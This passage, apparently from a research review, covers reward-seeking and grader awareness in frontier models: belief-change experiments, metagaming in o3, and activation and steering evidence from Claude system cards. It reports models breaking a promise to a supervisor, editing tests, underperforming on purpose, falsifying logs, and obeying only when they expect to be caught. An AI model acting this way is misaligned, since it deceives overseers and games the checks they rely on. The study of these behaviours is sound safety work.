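The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and did not include safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, every pair of parties and both directions of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

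On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps within pairs that excluded the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority described in its documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some others. On programming tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

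The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than the choice of quotation marks. They taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. In the test, the model needed administrator rights and a file-editing tool to finish a program, but the supervisor would grant the rights only if the model promised never to use the tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

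| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint kept its promise most often when it believed that the leadership wanted the task finished, so it was not following the leadership.

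The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had learned from any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more salient to the model.

Each percentage comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one coding-style experiment five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by only four to six points. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so that range understates how much copies can differ, but a gap of 78 points is very unlikely to be chance. The promise test closely resembled situations in the documents. But a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap at the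 early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grader. A model can do this out of habit, for example by skipping difficult tests, without being a reward-seeker. New beliefs about which coding style the grader prefers should change such a model's behavior no more than they change the original model's.

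Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured the grader over the three other parties on how to build lists. The average gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points before the training to 15 after it.

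The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the training had probably taught these models something more general than a few tricks. The smaller effect on Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had developed a weaker tendency to reward hack. But the effect may also have been smaller because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi comes from another company.

### What the models remember while they work

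When the researchers asked directly, every o3 checkpoint could say what the grader wanted. During programming tasks, the models often did not mention it, and any preferences they did mention were almost always the grader's. This is a problem for the contrastive design, which depends on the model facing conflicting preferences. A model that recalls only that the grader likes double quotation marks may assume that users like them too, and then belief transfer could still produce a gap.

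Højmark and colleagues argue that what a model recalls can depend on whom it is trying to please. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please the leadership. When it had also learned that the leadership wanted the opposite of EU law's preference, it gave EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When they trained it on the EU documents alone, it was always right, so it could learn the fact. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then chose the one that would please the leadership.

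The late o3 checkpoint may likewise think about the grader to please it. But frequently thinking about the grader is different from choosing the grader's wishes over someone else's, and the coding-style results do not fully separate the two.

Better recall also explains part of the increase during training. On the ten sets of tasks with an ethical or safety conflict, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with 1% for the early one. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only runs in which the model recalled a preference correctly. However, very few of the early checkpoint's runs qualified, and a run could qualify by recalling only the grader's preference.

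The promise test provides better evidence of a real conflict, at least in one transcript. The late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that it would lose the grader's approval if it failed the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reasoning was.

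### How deep the new beliefs go

A model could repeat the claims in its training documents, and even act on them, without believing them the way it believes other facts. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this by training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The trained model defended this view when answering questions and in debate.

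Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to cheat on coding problems with faulty tests. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by blackmailing someone or framing a colleague in a simulated office. Telling the model during this training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, but the documents did not, although they made the same point. Across runs, misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

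They argue that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one. This matters more for the honesty experiment than for the coding-style experiments, because a model trained to finish tasks may already associate finishing them with reward, whereas a grader's preference about quotation marks is new to it. The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour changed a great deal, so the documents clearly had an effect, but that effect could have been larger or smaller if the model had learned the same thing from experience.

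Fine-tuning also produces a new model, while researchers want to draw conclusions about the original. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives an example of this problem. To see whether Kimi K2.5 would underperform on purpose, the researchers taught it that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too highly on a test. It sometimes underperformed, but because it had concluded that the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer capable of doing well.

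In the reward-seeking study, Højmark and colleagues had language models scan about 80,000 runs for signs that a model doubted the documents. They found only one such run, in which a model that had learned to cheat suggested that the information about grading might be a red herring. A scan of written reasoning cannot detect unstated doubts, and the researchers expect more capable models may see through the method. They caution that most of the tasks were short programming exercises and that the evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run. They add that a failure to find reward-seeking might only mean that the documents had not changed what the model believed.

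### Which conditions these experiments meet

Of the four conditions for representing another component's goals, these experiments provide the most evidence for use. Changing what a model believed about its grader changed its behaviour in the predicted direction, both on neutral matters and on whether to keep a promise. The researchers did not examine activations, so the experiments do not show whether a linear probe could decode the information. The models' answers to direct questions show that they contained it, but the researchers had put it there. The results therefore show how a model uses information about a grader, not what o3 had learned about its real graders. Models' spontaneous reasoning about grading is more direct evidence of that.

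The experiments also do not show why a model would want to please its grader. It might care about high scores for their own sake, or it might seek them to protect some other goal, as in deceptive alignment. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals, which should matter only if the model is protecting those goals.

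No experiment has yet tested whether a model combines what its grader wants with what its grader knows. A grader that rewards honesty but reads only the finished program cannot penalise a model for breaking a promise it made to a supervisor in conversation. Researchers could teach two copies of a model that the grader rewards honesty, and teach only one of them that the grader never sees the conversation. If the copy taught both facts broke its promise more often than the other, it would be combining the grader's wants and knowledge, as people do when they expect Sally to look in the basket.

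## Reasoning about graders in the training and use of frontier models

Models also mention graders when researchers have not taught them about any, often in training and occasionally in ordinary use. This reasoning is harder to interpret than the results of the belief-change experiments because nobody controlled what the models believed.

### Metagaming in o3

In a tabletop game, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, apply the word to AI models that reason about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. In one of their tests, OpenAI's o3 had to log values that exceeded a permitted limit, and honest entries would bring penalties. While deciding what to write, o3 speculated that a language model might be scoring how believable its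 answer was.

Metagaming is broader than recognising a test. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether it thinks it is in training, in a test or in real use. A model can also metagame without representing its actual grader's goal. For example, it might correctly guess that a test concerns its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, even a dangerous one.

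Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had not included these tests. On capabilities tests, the share stayed at zero. An automated monitor also checked o3's reasoning for metagaming in the broader sense, which rose on both kinds of test.

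In the logging test, o3's metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase wasn't just a result of o3 writing more. o3 also doesn't seem to have become much better at recognising tests. According to a footnote in OpenAI's published version of the article, its ability to tell test transcripts from real ones, when asked afterwards, did not improve significantly over this period. It probably came to think about testing more readily.

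One experiment gives a clue to what prompts this reasoning. The researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below that threshold would block it. As training went on, o3 wrote more about the evaluation in the first version but not in the second. Both versions announced the evaluation, so o3 was not just reacting to material that looked like a test. It may have recognised the evaluation equally well in both, and written more about it only when a good score would have an unwelcome result. That would require o3 to connect its score with what its developers would do next, which goes beyond knowing which answers score well.

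o3's vocabulary changed too. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training. Later they became more common, and more often referred to something outside the story that was scoring or observing the model. It also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts by hand to notice these uses. A search for the word "grader" would have missed them, so a count of such reasoning can be too low even when the model writes it down.

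It is also unclear whether o3 distinguishes tests from real use as its developers do. It often used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. OpenAI's version of the article also describes steering o3 along directions meant to separate evaluation from deployment. This improved its behaviour on some tests and worsened it on others, and in some cases steering in either direction removed the misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya take this as support for the view that o3 does not rely on that distinction. As with other failed attempts at steering, they may instead have found the wrong direction.

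### From training to release

OpenAI went on to train o3 further, including for alignment, before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied a lot between tests.

| Test and measure | Late in capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task: metagaming | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberate underperformance: metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Deliberate underperformance: misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
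| Falsifying a log: metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Falsifying a log: misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The impossible coding task tests whether a model will claim to have finished work that cannot be done. Metagaming hardly fell on this task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can pass alignment training by adjusting its guess about what the grader rewards, without coming to care about the user.

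In the logging test, by contrast, both metagaming and falsification almost disappeared. o3 may have learned to keep honest logs for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have learned to stop writing about scoring while still thinking about it. The honest logs fit both explanations, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which was correct.

The underperformance test is a rare case in which both measures rose. The released model's misbehaviour there seemed to depend at least partly on what a high score would mean for its deployment or abilities. Reasoning about how a score will affect the model's own future is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues worried about than guessing which tests a program must pass is, but it does not show that o3 had a lasting goal to protect.

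Metagaming is also a poor predictor of misbehavior. In a test where o3 could falsify its answers to a safety board's survey, metagaming rose during capabilities training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The researchers found no sign that o3 had adopted a villainous persona, and successful reward hacking remained very rare across its training tasks.

Metagaming was much rarer in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. These rates are not comparable, since they come from different models and one counts conversations while the other counts turns. Both may also be too low, because people reviewed only what a monitor had flagged. The models showed no awareness that they were in deployment in any of the confirmed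 cases, which fits metagaming being a habit carried over from training.

### Signs of graders in a model's activations

Counting how often a model writes about graders misses cases where it represents them without writing about them. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of runs but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of runs, the model took such an action without writing about graders.

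Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report published with the model, describes both written and unwritten signs that the model reasoned about graders. The written signs come from early in its training, when it was learning to operate ordinary software on a bare computer. Although nothing in these tasks clearly indicated grading, the model listed what "the grader probably checks" when it had to add a post to a business's social media schedule. The list included whether the post contained a discount code and left out hashtags.

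In another case, a user wanted a lesson to go live on a certain date, but the computer's clock showed that the date had passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set earlier and considered how to satisfy the grader, instead of asking the user about the date. This is a little like a false-belief test, because the model attributed to the grader a view of the world that differed from its own and reasoned about what the grader would want given that view. Of the observations described here, this one comes closest to the condition of combination, though it is a single transcript that Anthropic chose as an illustration.

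Anthropic did not see clear instances of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also showed less concerning behaviour overall than its predecessors. As with o3's logs, the absence could mean that the model thought less about graders or only wrote less about them, so Anthropic also looked for grader awareness in the model's activations.

1. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning.
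2. In each episode, they recorded the activations in a middle layer at 50 random tokens from the model's own turns.
3. A tool called a natural language autoencoder turned each set of activations into a short description in words.
4. A classifier based on Claude judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric.
5. The researchers also tracked whether the prompt had mentioned grading and whether the model had written about it.

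In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions pointed to a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. A second classifier flagged 0.5% of the sample as episodes in which the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and Anthropic notes that many of them may be harmless.

The 5% figure could be wrong in either direction. Suppose one flagged description out of the 50 sampled is enough to flag an episode. If the process wrongly flags one description in a thousand, it will flag about 4.9% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of episodes in which the model never thought about a grader. If a model represents a grader at 1% of its tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss this about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

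Earlier experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the tool's references to graders are not simply made up, but Anthropic does not trust it for precise rates. The figure is also an average over training, so it doesn't show whether the finished model still reasoned about graders without writing about them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds the concern that many of Anthropic's evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, a Claude classifier might label any description of careful checking as a reference to a grader.

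Even an accurate count would show only that the activations contain this information. Anthropic did intervene on a related representation, Opus 4.8's awareness of being evaluated. In the scenarios where inhibiting this awareness increased misbehaviour most, the model often identified a relevant concern in its reasoning, then ignored or omitted it in its final response. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being evaluated makes the model somewhat more honest and thorough. But the intervention also made the model's output worse in general, which could explain some of the change.

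### Steering against the grader

Anthropic ran a more direct test on its next model, which it released in two configurations with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that grader awareness increased during training, varied between groups of coding environments, and was lower in deployment settings. Højmark and colleagues summarise the evidence from the model's internals. Linear probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

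This is the best evidence that a frontier model uses information about its grader that researchers did not implant. If the model had been using that information to score well, interfering with it should lower the reward, but so should anything that makes the model worse at programming. Anthropic's finding that the steering affected how the model communicated in coding environments helps separate these explanations, because a loss of programming skill alone would not obviously have that effect. The model may have been using what it represented about the grader partly to decide how to present its work.

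The results leave open how much the model represents about the grader's goal. A probe that separates hackable environments from others could be detecting the type of problem or the way the tests are set up. Steering against grader awareness could remove only a general expectation that the work will be scored, and leave intact any information about what earns a high score.

### Is this ordinary test-taking?

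People taking exams think about what the examiner wants, and we don't usually see this as sinister. A model that has spent much of its training on graded tasks might be expected to do the same. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning about graders looks innocent in this way, and "the grader" there may mean little more than a careful reader of the request. The checks it imagined for the social media post closely followed the user's own instructions. In another task, it saw two workable ways to define a filter for a web analytics query and chose the more readable one with the grader in mind.

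A sceptic can also object to the definition of metagaming, because it is often unclear what lies outside the story of a task. Two people may send the same request for a program, both intending to test it, and only one may regard the tests as part of the task. The model sees only the text, so to work out which person wrote it, the model has to think about where the text came from and why, which could itself count as metagaming. In one of the transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published, the question was whether a text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and it is hard to see how o3 could have answered that without reasoning about oversight.

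Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept much of this. They say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and that o3's writing does not straightforwardly reveal why it misbehaved. They included the question about oversight as an example of reasoning that is hard to interpret. They worry that a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to notice misbehavior may behave differently when it believes it is not being checked.

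Some of their examples also fit the definition better than the question about oversight does. In one, o3 had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone would see that it had run code, concluded that they would, and decided to obey. The instruction was reason enough to comply, yet o3's decision seemed to depend on whether it would be caught. We would worry more about an exam candidate who reasoned this way than about one who wondered what the examiner was looking for.

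In an example from Højmark and colleagues, the user asked for an odd number, but data accompanying the request showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint disregarded the request and did what the grader rewarded. The researchers chose this transcript for illustration, and the model might have taken the data as a correction to the request. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also co-wrote the belief-change study, whose method does not depend on interpreting written reasoning.

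If the test-taking explanation is right, it supports the claim that models represent their graders' goals, whether or not this behaviour is worrying. A student who studies an examiner's preferences and writes to please her has a model of the examiner, even if the motive is innocent.

Habit is a more serious alternative explanation to that claim. A model might write "the grader probably checks" because similar phrases went with high scores in training, then give the answer it would have given anyway. This would explain why models sometimes mention graders in real use without any sign of knowing what setting they are in. It fits less well with the results from Fable 5, where interfering with the representation of the grader changed what the model did, or with o3's greater attention to an evaluation when a high score would block its deployment. Both accounts could be right about different cases,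 since a model may rely on a fixed habit for easy tasks and work out what the grader wants only when the answer depends on it.
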